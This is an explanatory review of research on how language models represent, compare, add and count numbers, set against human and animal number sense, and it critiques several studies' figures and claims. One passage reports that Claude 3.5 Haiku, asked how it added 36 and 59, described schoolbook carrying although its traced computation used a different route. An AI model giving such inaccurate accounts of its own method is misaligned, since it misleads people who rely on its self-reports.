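Because comparing digits is too easy for most models, the main task had them compare quantities written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". It used 1,500 pairs, with ratios between the two quantities from 1.05 to 3. Other tasks used percentages, such as 47% of 89 against 38% of 112, or put the two quantities in a short passage. The table shows how often each model was right.

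| Task | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Different forms (main task) | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| Percentages | 57.9% | 69.0% |
| Short passage | 90.6% | 86.3% |
| Digits | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| Durations | 47.9% | 47.1% |
| Distances | 49.7% | 50.0% |

On the main task, the ratio between the quantities predicted Llama's accuracy better than their difference did, as Weber's law requires. Cacioli estimated a Weber fraction of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.36). Mistral's accuracy depended more on the difference, and its Weber fraction was 0.53.

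Qwen scored 83.9% and showed a clearer ratio effect than Llama. Qwen's estimated Weber fraction was 0.18, but the interval ran from 0.04 to 1.53. At the low end, Qwen could tell 104 from 100, while at the high end the larger number would have to be about 253.

Mistral scored 50% on digits because it chose answers by their position. Cacioli concludes that instruction tuning never connected Mistral's representation of numbers to its answers. However, both main models were at least 97% accurate on the digit comparisons in the patching experiment, which used different prompts. Mistral can evidently compare digits, so the first set of prompts is the more likely cause of its failure. The prompts in the registered plan had also produced 50% accuracy and a bias towards one position, until Cacioli labelled the options A and B and added each model's chat format.

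The same doubt applies to the base version of Llama. Its logarithmic spacing was at least as clear as the tuned version's, but it scored 50% on the main task. Cacioli concludes that models learn the spacing when they learn to predict text, and learn to use it during instruction tuning. But a base model has not been trained to answer multiple-choice questions, so it might still use magnitude when it continues a sentence such as "Three dozen is more than".

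The durations and distances were in mixed units, so a model might have to compare 200 days with one year, which requires converting units as well as judging size. Cacioli found that equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, had less similar hidden states than unequal quantities in the same unit. His registered plan included a single-unit version for that case, but he did not run it, reasoning that both models were at chance anyway. The results therefore can't show whether the models would use their logarithmic spacing of durations if no conversion were needed.

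Cacioli calls this spacing "necessary but not sufficient" for comparing magnitudes. The study cannot show that the spacing is necessary, because every model tested had it.

### Is a Weber fraction of 0.20 human?

Cacioli says Llama's Weber fraction is within the human range, which he gives as 0.10 to 0.25. He cites Dehaene's *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law* (2003), but that article gives no such range, and the data it presents come from monkeys judging small groups of dots.

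The range is about right for people judging dots. Dehaene (2007), in *Symbols and quantities in parietal cortex*, puts the adult Weber fraction at about 0.15 to 0.20. *On the functional independence of numerical acuity and visual working memory* reports an average of 0.20 for people who compared groups of dots with a reference group of 16 or 32. Older groups tended to have smaller Weber fractions in the 115 samples that *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks* brings together.

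Dots are a poor comparison for phrases such as "three dozen", though. People with enough time can work out that three dozen is 36 and compare it correctly with another number, however close. Cacioli did not give his task to people. Dehaene also suggests that learning number symbols makes the mental number line more precise and more evenly spaced. If he is right, people's Weber fraction should be smaller for symbols than for dots.

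A Weber fraction also predicts how accuracy should rise with the ratio, which makes it possible to check whether 0.20 describes Llama at all. *Methodological aspects to be considered when measuring the approximate number system (ANS)* gives the usual formula for comparing dots, which is equivalent to

P = Φ(|a − b| / (w√(a² + b²)))

where P is the probability of a correct answer, a and b are the two numbers, w is the Weber fraction, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. The next table applies this formula to Llama's results. The calculation is not in the study.

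| Ratio | Accuracy if w = 0.2 | Llama's accuracy | w that would give Llama's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 57% | 75% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 89% | 0.51 |

With a Weber fraction of 0.2, accuracy should reach 92% at a ratio of 1.5. Llama was much more accurate than this Weber fraction predicts on the closest pairs and much less accurate on the most distant ones, and the two ends of its accuracy curve imply Weber fractions that differ by a factor of ten. Krajcsi and colleagues point out that the right Weber fraction should match both the average error rate and the pattern of performance across pairs, but no single value does both for Llama.

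Careless errors cannot explain the mismatch. If Llama had guessed on about a fifth of all pairs, it would score 89% at a ratio of 3, but only 55% at 1.05. More likely, Llama worked out some pairs exactly and guessed on others. A model that worked out half the pairs and guessed at random on the rest would score 75% however close the numbers were. If its guesses drew on even a vague sense of size, its accuracy would rise with the ratio.

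Llama's accuracy depends on ratio, but describing its Weber fraction as human-like is misleading. The estimate has a wide interval, the human figures come from a different task, and the accuracy curve has the wrong shape.

### Spacing and noise

How well a person or model can tell two numbers apart depends on the noise in their representations as well as the spacing between them. In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli (2026) measured this noise using the hidden states from his first study, by calculating how much each number's representation varied across the five sentences. He modelled the noise as proportional to n^α, where n is the number. If α is 1, the noise grows in proportion to the number, and if α is 0, it is the same for all numbers.

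The average α was between −0.03 and −0.05 in the three models, so the scatter shrank slightly as the numbers grew. α was between −0.09 and −0.21 along the main direction in which the numbers' hidden states differed. Cacioli concludes that the models have the spacing found in people and animals but the opposite kind of noise.

That conclusion is too strong for the first result. On a logarithmic number line, Weber's law requires constant noise, so an α of −0.04 is close to what Dehaene's logarithmic model of human number sense predicts.

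The second result does depart from that model. At the tuned Llama model's value of −0.19, the scatter for 1,000 would be about a quarter of the scatter for 1, which would make two large numbers easier to tell apart than two small ones with the same ratio. But Cacioli acknowledges that differences between sentences are only a rough stand-in for noise. When a model compares two numbers in one sentence, both have the same surrounding text, so much of this variation may not affect the comparison.

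### Changing the encoded magnitude

To test whether the models use magnitude, Cacioli trained a probe to predict the logarithm of a number from its hidden state. He then shifted hidden states along the probe's direction while the models answered 200 comparison questions, and compared the effect with that of shifts along ten random directions. The registered version used digits, which the models compared almost perfectly, leaving little room for their answers to change, so he repeated the experiment with questions from the main task.

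| Model and layer | Average change in answer probability | Compared with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.1 times |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.001 | 1.2 times |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.9 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.3 times |

Each model's later layer is the one where its spacing was closest to logarithmic. At the earlier layers, larger shifts also had larger effects. This is decent evidence that encoded magnitude influences the comparisons, although the largest average effect was less than three percentage points.

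The study reports inconsistent figures for Llama's layer 23. Its table gives an effect of 0.001, but its text gives 0.011, compared with 0.009 for random directions. If the text is right, the effect at layer 23 is about two-fifths of the effect at layer 5, rather than a small fraction of it, but still barely larger than the effect of a random direction.

Cacioli concludes that the models do not use the later, clearer number line to compare quantities, but he also explains why his method could have missed such use. The probe had 4,096 values to fit 26 numbers, so it fitted perfectly at every layer, and many other directions would have fitted just as well. He checked that the probe's direction agreed with the main direction of variation among the numbers, but tested only one direction at each layer. In the very small model that Hindupur, Fel and Ba studied, a probe's direction was about 78°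 from the one the model used. A model could also combine several directions in a way that shifting along just one would not reveal.

Alternatively, the later layers may have seemed inactive because information about the two quantities had already moved to another token. A model produces its answer at the last token, so the information has to move there from the quantities' own tokens. After that, changing the hidden state at a quantity's own token has little effect, even if magnitude still determines the answer. This alone could explain the result if Cacioli shifted the hidden states at the quantities' tokens.

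El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, found a similar pattern with numbers that the models had to recall. They asked questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi, using people whose birth years the model knew. Five directions in the hidden states for the names could together predict the birth years with an R² above 0.8. They then shifted the hidden state at the last token of the second name along the first of these directions and counted how often the answer changed.

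In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, shifting magnitude at the name changed more answers than shifting along a random direction, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. In Mistral, the effect peaked around layer 11 and disappeared around layer 16. The timing explanation fits well because the shift was made at the name, not at the end of the question. Shifting magnitude at the last token in the later layers would test this explanation.

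El-Shangiti and colleagues give stronger evidence than the Weber's-law study that models use magnitude information, because their shifts changed the answers and not just the probabilities. But they counted changes in either direction, even though, if the model uses the birth year, making the second person younger should only turn "no" into "yes". For latitudes, which Llama compared correctly only 56% of the time, the shift had little more effect than a random one.

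### Knowing which number is larger without saying so

Yuchi and colleagues' questions in mixed notation, such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger, show a much wider gap between what models encode and what they answer. For each of seven open models, the researchers trained a linear probe to pick the larger number from the hidden state at the end of the question. They trained the probe on 8,000 questions and tested it on 1,600 others. The models themselves answered after seeing one worked example.

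| Model | Probe | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5% | 53.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4% | 50.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 50.0% |

GPT-4.1, a larger model from OpenAI, answered 94% of the questions correctly, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini answered 92%, but neither model's hidden states are available for probing.

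The two numbers in each pair had the same number of digits, so the exponent alone could not give the probe the answer. The first digits nearly could. If the researchers drew the numbers evenly, the first digits would differ in 8 of every 9 pairs. A probe that compared them and guessed on the rest would be right in

8/9 + ½ × 1/9 = 94%

of cases, by a calculation that is not in the study. This is about as good as the weakest probes, though the best ones must have read more than the first digit.

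The probe might also be doing the comparison itself. If the hidden state contains the logarithms of both numbers separately, a linear probe can subtract one from the other. Its success then shows that the model has gathered both magnitudes at the end of the question, but not that it has compared them.

Yuchi and colleagues think that some of the models compare the magnitudes of two numbers. In four of the seven models, the comparison probe was much more accurate than comparing two separately predicted magnitudes, especially when the numbers were close. This is suggestive, but they trained the magnitude probes on numbers with two to nine digits, so those probes did not need to distinguish close values very precisely.

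Some wrong answers come from misunderstanding the task. Llama-2-7B always chose the position that had held the right answer in the worked example, and switched when the researchers swapped the numbers in that example. All the models improved with more examples, up to about five. But when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other, the small models remained close to chance, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini got 75% to 85% right.

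A model may also use a quantity for one kind of answer but not another. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that never gave the right number for pictures of 50 to 99 objects, a range beyond its training, but correctly answered more than 70% of questions about which quantity was larger. The models that Yuchi and colleagues tested, by contrast, had trouble with comparison itself. Saying that a model "cannot use" its magnitude information therefore means little unless the task is specified.

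### What fine-tuning shows about cause

Yuchi and colleagues then trained the seven models on the 8,000 questions they had used for the probes. The models' average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 91.6%. Much of the original gap therefore arose because the probes had thousands of examples and the models had only one.

They also tried training with an extra objective:

total loss = loss on the written answer + 0.02 × loss of the probe

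Training now required each model to write the right answer and to make that answer easy for a probe to read from a hidden state 90% of the way through the layers. Average accuracy rose by a further 3.2 percentage points to 94.8%, which removed 38% of the remaining errors. Nearly half of the gain came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which rose from 84.1% to 95.2%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell slightly, from 96.4% to 95.8%.

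The researchers conclude that better internal knowledge causes better answers. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that extra training on which number is larger helps most models answer that question correctly. The probe's objective teaches the same correct answers as the main objective, and the training could change both how a model represents numbers and how it turns that representation into an answer, so the gain could come from either change.

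In another version, the extra objective rewarded accurate magnitudes instead of correct comparisons, and it brought no improvement. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the magnitudes were already accurate enough. That is plausible, but it means the experiment provides no evidence that more accurate magnitudes improve comparisons.

They acknowledge that they did not change the hidden states while a model was answering. Doing so would test more directly whether the model uses the magnitude information. For the question about 5.7 × 10² and 580, researchers could gradually increase the encoded magnitude of the first number. If the model compares magnitudes, its answer should switch when the encoded value passes 580.

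## How models add and count internally

Comparing two numbers only requires knowing which is larger, but adding them requires a procedure, and different procedures can give the same answer. Someone might add 36 and 59 by carrying a ten, as schools teach, or by adding 60 to 36 and subtracting 1. A model that answers 95 might use either method, or one that nobody teaches.

### Tracing 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced this sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second model to imitate the neurons using 30 million units called features. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. For any prompt, the researchers could then graph which features influenced which others.

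For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel paths. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together, the rough estimate and the last digit are enough to give the answer. Numbers ending in 5 lie ten apart, and 95 is the closest of them to 92. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would also give 95. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85, which has the right last digit but is off by ten. Levy and Geva found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, many of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of ten, although that was a different model on a harder task.

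The step from 6 and 9 to 5 works like an entry in an addition table, and the model also uses it outside arithmetic problems. The same feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, because they made the change in the original model and not in the imitation.

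When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The graph for this longer prompt showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do arithmetic by a separate process. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence that it calculates as people do.

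The researchers got a satisfying picture from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published the successes. The model may well add other numbers, or even these two, in ways the graph doesn't show.

### Rough and exact arithmetic in people

People also seem to have separate resources for exact and approximate arithmetic. Dehaene's triple-code model separates memorised sums from the number line, and the patient who placed 3 midway between 4 and 8 had kept some of the sums but lost much of his sense of quantity. Lindsey and colleagues note that many people, like the model, have memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, but that the rest of the model's strategy differs from the standard human methods.

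The model's "rough" path is much more precise than the human system it resembles. Adults have a Weber fraction of about 0.15 to 0.20 for dots, so their estimates of a quantity of 95 would typically scatter by 14 to 19. Only 21% to 27% of those estimates would fall between 90 and 100, by a calculation that is not in the study. Someone who combined such an estimate with the correct last digit would usually get the tens wrong. To be right 95% of the time, they would need a Weber fraction of about 0.03. Learning digits may sharpen the number line, as Dehaene suggests, but it would have to sharpen it a great deal to reach that precision.

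The two resources also seem to work together differently in people and in the model. The patient's case suggests that people can lose one and keep the other, but not that they normally get an exact answer by combining an estimate with a last digit. In the schoolbook method, people carry the 1 from 15 into the tens column. The model's last-digit path drops that 1, and its rough path compensates. Hu and Wang found that people took longer on written sums with a carry, so carrying is probably a real step for them.

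People's mistakes could help test this. If the correct sum is 95, an answer of 85 could come from either a low estimate or a forgotten carry. An answer of 105 would fit a high estimate better, since forgetting a carry never makes the sum too large.

### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models store numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They proposed that the hidden state for a number a is approximately

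h(a) = C · B(a)

where C is a table of weights fitted to the model and B(a) is a list of nine values: a itself, plus

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The value a gives a straight number line. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, where positions repeat every T numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and the researchers use that name for the whole code.

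A model could add on these circles by rotation, as if turning the hand of a clock. Turning by the angle for 36 and then by the angle for 59 gives the angle for 95:

| Period T | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, without full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

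Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10, which makes the last digit much more reliable. The straight line can separate sums such as 95 and 195, which have the same position on every circle. As in Claude, a coarse code and a fine one together determine the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark trace the idea to earlier work. Nanda and colleagues (2023) proposed the clock method, in which tiny models add numbers the way hours add on a clock face. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that wave patterns, or Fourier features, were critical for addition in a version of GPT-2 with extra training.

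To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the hidden state at that number with various reconstructions of the hidden state for the right number. The better a reconstruction preserves the information the model uses, the more it should raise the logit of the right answer. The table gives the rise for each reconstruction at its best layer.

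| Inserted state | Rise in logit |
|---|---|
| The real hidden state | 8.34 |
| Helix (circles and line) | 7.21 |
| Circles only | 6.83 |
| Main directions of variation | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The circles alone recovered 82% of the full effect, and adding the line raised this only to 86%. The polynomial, a smooth function of the number's size, recovered 37%. So GPT-J seems to add mostly with repeating codes and gets little help from a straight number line. It may still use a number's rough size, which the circle with period 100 also encodes.

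Two controls support the result. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, and removing the helix from the hidden state harmed addition about as much as removing the entire state. But for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, the main directions of variation preserved more of what the task required than the helix did. Models probably also store information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

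The rotation itself is still missing from the evidence. A model could perform it using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in the model. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models.

They compare the helix to people's use of decimal digits, and straight-line addition to a slide rule, on which small errors of position make the answer wrong. The comparison reasonably explains why a repeating code is useful. But people write digits as symbols and learn rules for combining them, and no known evidence shows that they turn digits into angles.

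### A collection of simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied neurons in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and reached a different conclusion. They found that many neurons follow simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron raises the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the most likely answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

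About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of Llama's arithmetic. The researchers defined the types of rule by hand, and an automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type. Accuracy was about 95% before any neurons were switched off. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. This is strong evidence that the neurons matter, though the categories reflect patterns that people find easy to recognise.

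In Pythia, the rules already accounted for most of the arithmetic at the earliest point examined, about a sixth of the way through training, so they do not seem to replace an earlier, more general method. The final set of neurons then built up gradually.

The helix and the collection of rules are more compatible than they sound. A neuron that responds to every number ending in 6 follows a pattern with a period of ten, and one that responds to a broad range follows a slower pattern. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons with waves fitted to it, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features play a part but think these features explain only some of the rules. The remaining dispute is over whether the neurons carry out one general procedure or many partial ones that happen to converge on the right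 answer.

Neither description matches column addition. Nikankin and colleagues note that their models combine several digits in one token, while people learn methods that handle each digit separately. Models that read one digit at a time might therefore add in a more familiar way. Fu and colleagues give another reason not to generalise. When they trained models on addition alone, the tokenizer determined whether Fourier structure appeared. When each number was a single token, models that learned the same sums could store the numbers differently, depending unpredictably on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training.

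### Months and carries

A model's method may also differ from the one its representations suggest. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does this even though it arranges the months in a circle, where moving halfway round would give the same answer.

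The evidence comes from copying part of a hidden state from one prompt to another. Copying it from the question about August into an ordinary sum tended to make the model answer 14, and copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make it answer February. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in their layer, helped to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The model also often had the right sum when its answer was wrong. In 63% of the month questions it got wrong, the copied state still produced the correct sum.

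Longer sums raise the problem of carrying. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. A model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to anticipate any carry from columns it has not yet written. They propose that it estimates a continuous quantity:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on. The carry is the whole-number part of Φ. Take the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136. The tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and the carry makes that 6, as in the correct answer, 651.

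If the model's estimate of Φ is noisy, most of its mistakes should occur when Φ is close to a whole number, and each should change a digit by one. Wen and colleagues report this pattern. A model that used only the next one or two columns would also fail near whole numbers, but only by missing carries, which makes digits too low. Wen and colleagues report digits that are too high as well as too low, which fits noise better.

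Noisy quantities are central to theories of human number sense, but the parallel with models is weak. The noise proposed for models has the same spread at every value, whereas Weber's law requires the spread to grow with the value if quantities are evenly spaced. People who add on paper also work from the right, so they know each carry before they need it.

### Counting characters in a line

All these tasks involve numerals or words with a fixed order, but a model sometimes has to track a quantity that the text never states. In documents with a fixed line width, it has to predict where each line will end, but its tokens do not come with character counts. This may be the closest a text model gets to estimating how many dots are in a group, although it measures length rather than counting separate objects.

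*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. In the main example, lines can have up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word needs ten more. The model correctly predicts a line break.

In the model studied, ten features respond to different ranges of the character count. One responds to roughly 35 to 55 characters and another to 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, and they widen as the count grows.

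The model's representations of the counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve that needs six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a high probe score doesn't show that the number line is straight. A curve can keep 150 neighbouring values distinguishable in less space than a straight line, which would have to be very long.

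To calculate how much room is left on the line, the model compares the curve for the current count with a similar curve for the line width. Attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, rotate one curve so that it aligns with the other when the count is slightly below the width. Several heads do this at different offsets, and their combined output gives a precise estimate of the remaining space.

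The model uses this code. Removing its six dimensions substantially affected predictions only where a line break came next. Replacing the state with the average state for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

The researchers also disrupted the estimate without changing the line's length. They inserted "@@", which marks a new section in records of code changes. Some of the heads then split their attention between these characters and the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the break correctly. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. Gurnee and colleagues see a suggestive parallel with visual illusions, in which a misleading cue changes how long a line looks, but do not claim a direct analogy.

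### Neurons that respond to number

Their comparison with biology is strongest for the widening ranges. In 2003, Nieder and Miller described monkey neurons that respond most to a particular number of items and less to numbers further away. *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex* describes the kind of task researchers use, in which a monkey sees some dots, remembers their number during a delay, and responds if the next group has the same number. One neuron in such an experiment responded most to six dots, both while the monkey saw them and while it remembered them.

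*Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes similar neurons in people, monkeys and birds. In all three, neurons that respond most strongly to larger numbers also respond to a wider range of numbers, which would help to explain the size effect. *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* reports the same pattern in measurements of larger areas of the human brain, where it appeared in every number map of every participant.

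The resemblance is real, but the widening may not require a human-like mechanism. *Recognition ability of untrained neural networks to symbolic numbers* reports it in an untrained network, where units that preferred larger numbers of items had broader responses, much as in animals. If a network can show this pattern without training, finding it in a trained model is weak evidence of what the model learned or why.

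The way Claude counts suggests another explanation for why the features' ranges widen. Some of its early attention heads estimate the character count by multiplying the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correcting for long or short tokens. If the remaining errors are independent from token to token, the total error grows with the square root of the count. A line four times as long would then have twice the error, not four times the error as Weber's law predicts. Measuring how quickly the ranges widen would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could repeat the test on other models, since Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, have published code to look for the same curve in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia.

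Brains also use more than one kind of number code. *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area* reports that, of 57 neurons in one part of the monkey brain, 14 responded more strongly as the number of items grew and 17 responded less strongly. So there is also a biological counterpart to a direction in a model along which magnitude steadily increases. Because researchers can compare a model with either kind of code, they can find a match for many different models.

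The memorised one-digit sums and the widening ranges are the best candidates for what models share with people. Rotating number codes, and exact sums built from a fine estimate and a last digit, have no known human counterpart. This may partly be because researchers can change individual features while a model adds 36 and 59 but cannot do the same in a person.

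## Why training on text could produce a compressed number line

Nobody builds a number line into a language model, so any number line a model has must come from training. Shah and colleagues proposed that the human number line is "latent in the statistical structure of the linguistic environment, and thus learnable".

A model could learn about the size of numbers from text in several ways. Small numbers appear more often than large ones, so a model gets more training on 3 than on 830. Numbers of similar size also appear in similar contexts. Writers put 20 and 30 in the same phrase ("20 or 30 guests") and use both with words such as "minutes". Some sentences also state facts about quantities directly, such as that a dozen is twelve or that nine is more than eight.

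### How often each number appears

*Cross-linguistic regularities in the frequency of number words* (Dehaene and Mehler, 1992) found that in several languages, number words become rarer as the numbers grow, with peaks at reference numbers such as 10, 20 and 100.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* adds a count of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages. There were 6,046,515 of them, and their frequencies roughly followed a power law:

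p(n) ∝ n^(−α), with α = 0.773

A number ten times as large therefore appeared about a sixth as often. The power law is only an approximation. In the same count, the frequencies of first digits were within 1 to 2 percentage points of Benford's law, under which about 30% of numbers begin with 1, whereas a pure power law with this α would give about 26% (a calculation not in the study). OpenWebText is also only a stand-in for the training text of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, whose developers have not released that text.

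Skewed frequencies could produce a logarithmic line in a rather trivial way. Taking logarithms of the power law gives

ln p(n) = −α ln n + constant

so a model that stored only how common each number is, on a logarithmic scale, would space the numbers logarithmically without representing their size at all. Cacioli tested this idea with 26 nouns that were about as common as his 26 numbers. The distances between the nouns' hidden states correlated at only 0.04 to 0.17 with differences in frequency rank, and at 0.41 to 0.66 with differences in meaning.

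That makes it unlikely that the line reflects frequency alone, although frequency might matter more among numbers, which have similar meanings, than among assorted nouns. Round numbers would be a sharper test. Since 100 is much more common than 97, a line based only on frequency would put 100 among much smaller numbers.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) also counts against a simple frequency account. It reports that models which turn text into vectors did not consistently handle common numbers better than rare ones. But the researchers measured how common a number was only indirectly, from the length of its embedding.

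### What efficient coding predicts

Frequency has a subtler role in efficient coding, the theory that a system with limited resources should represent common values more finely than rare ones. In *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*, Ganguli and Simoncelli (2012) worked out how neurons should represent a quantity when the number of neurons and the number of electrical spikes are both fixed. They found that the neurons transmit the most information when their resolution, defined as 1 divided by the smallest difference they can detect, is proportional to how often each value occurs.

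A number's position on the line is the resolution added up from 1 to that number:

F(n) = ∫₁ⁿ x^(−α) dx

If α is 1, this equals ln n, and the line is logarithmic. For any other α it equals

F(n) = (n^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)

so positions follow a power of n with exponent 1 − α. The OpenWebText frequencies give an exponent of 0.23, while the exponent that Cacioli fitted to the models' hidden states was about 0.01. The table shows how much of a line from 1 to 1,000 each exponent gives to each range of numbers.

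| Line | Exponent | 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | – | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Fitted to the models | 0.01 | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| Predicted from α = 0.773 | 0.23 | 18% | 30% | 51% |
| Evenly spaced | 1 | 1% | 9% | 90% |

The theory predicts compression, but noticeably less than Cacioli found. He argues that an α of 0.77 is close enough to 1 because Ganguli and Simoncelli's framework gives roughly logarithmic compression for any α from 0.5 to 1.5, but their formula does not support this. On a line from 1 to 1,000, an α of 0.5 gives square-root spacing, with 71% of the length between 100 and 1,000, while an α of 1.5 puts 71% between 1 and 10. Weber's law would not hold at 0.77 either, because the Weber fraction at 1,000 would be about a fifth of its value at 1.

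Cacioli suggests that the models compress numbers more than the theory predicts because they have no biological limits on energy use, or because numbers have to share space with everything else a model represents. Both are possible, but neither is part of the theory's prediction. The fitted exponent may also be inexact. It was 0.01 in all three models, possibly because the fitting procedure stopped at the lowest value it allowed.

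The prediction also depends on what the neurons are optimised for. Ganguli and Simoncelli show that if the goal is instead to minimise the average squared discrimination error, the number of neurons devoted to each value should follow the square root of its frequency. Firing rates also change, so resolution follows only the fourth root. With the OpenWebText frequencies, this gives an exponent of 0.81, which is close to even spacing. *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016) reports that this alternative fits sensory data less well than maximising information does.

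A language model is trained to predict the next token, so it has neither goal, and it has no spikes to conserve or neural noise to overcome. Efficient coding also assumes that the quantity is already ordered. It can explain why a system might represent 8 more finely than 800, but not how a model learns from text that 8 lies between 7 and 9.

### The company numbers keep

The order could come from context. Karkada and colleagues studied word embeddings, which simple programs learn from how often words appear near one another. Their theory assumes that two related words a and b appear together with probability

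P(a, b) = P(a) · P(b) · C(distance between a and b)

where C depends only on how far apart the words' meanings lie, such as the number of months between April and July. They show that the similarity of the two words' vectors then also depends only on that distance. They mention number lines as a possible case but tested months, years and places.

The same theory would produce a compressed number line if the relevant distance between numbers were the gap between their logarithms. Allowing for how common each number is, 20 and 30 would then appear together as readily as 200 and 300. If the association weakens exponentially with distance, as Karkada and colleagues found for months and years, the squared distance between the vectors for a smaller number a and a larger number b is proportional to

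1 − (a/b)^k

where k sets how quickly the association weakens. This depends only on the ratio, so context could produce a ratio effect even if all numbers were equally common. With k = 1, it becomes (b − a)/b, the formula that Marjieh and colleagues fitted to models' similarity ratings. Whether numbers in text really follow this rule is a matter of counting, which would be much cheaper than training a model.

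Numbers may not need to appear together in text for a model to learn their order. When Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence between two months from their data, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and they were enough to keep the months in order. Words such as "few" and "crowd" might do the same for numbers.

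Researchers looked for number lines in word vectors before the current language models. Rinaldi and Marelli (2020) found several features of the approximate number system in vectors for number words in English, German, Russian, Chinese and other languages. From the variance of the vectors, they concluded that people use larger numbers less precisely. *Numbers in Context* raises the objection that these vectors mix all the uses of a number, including labels and positions in a list, while the approximate number system concerns only quantities.

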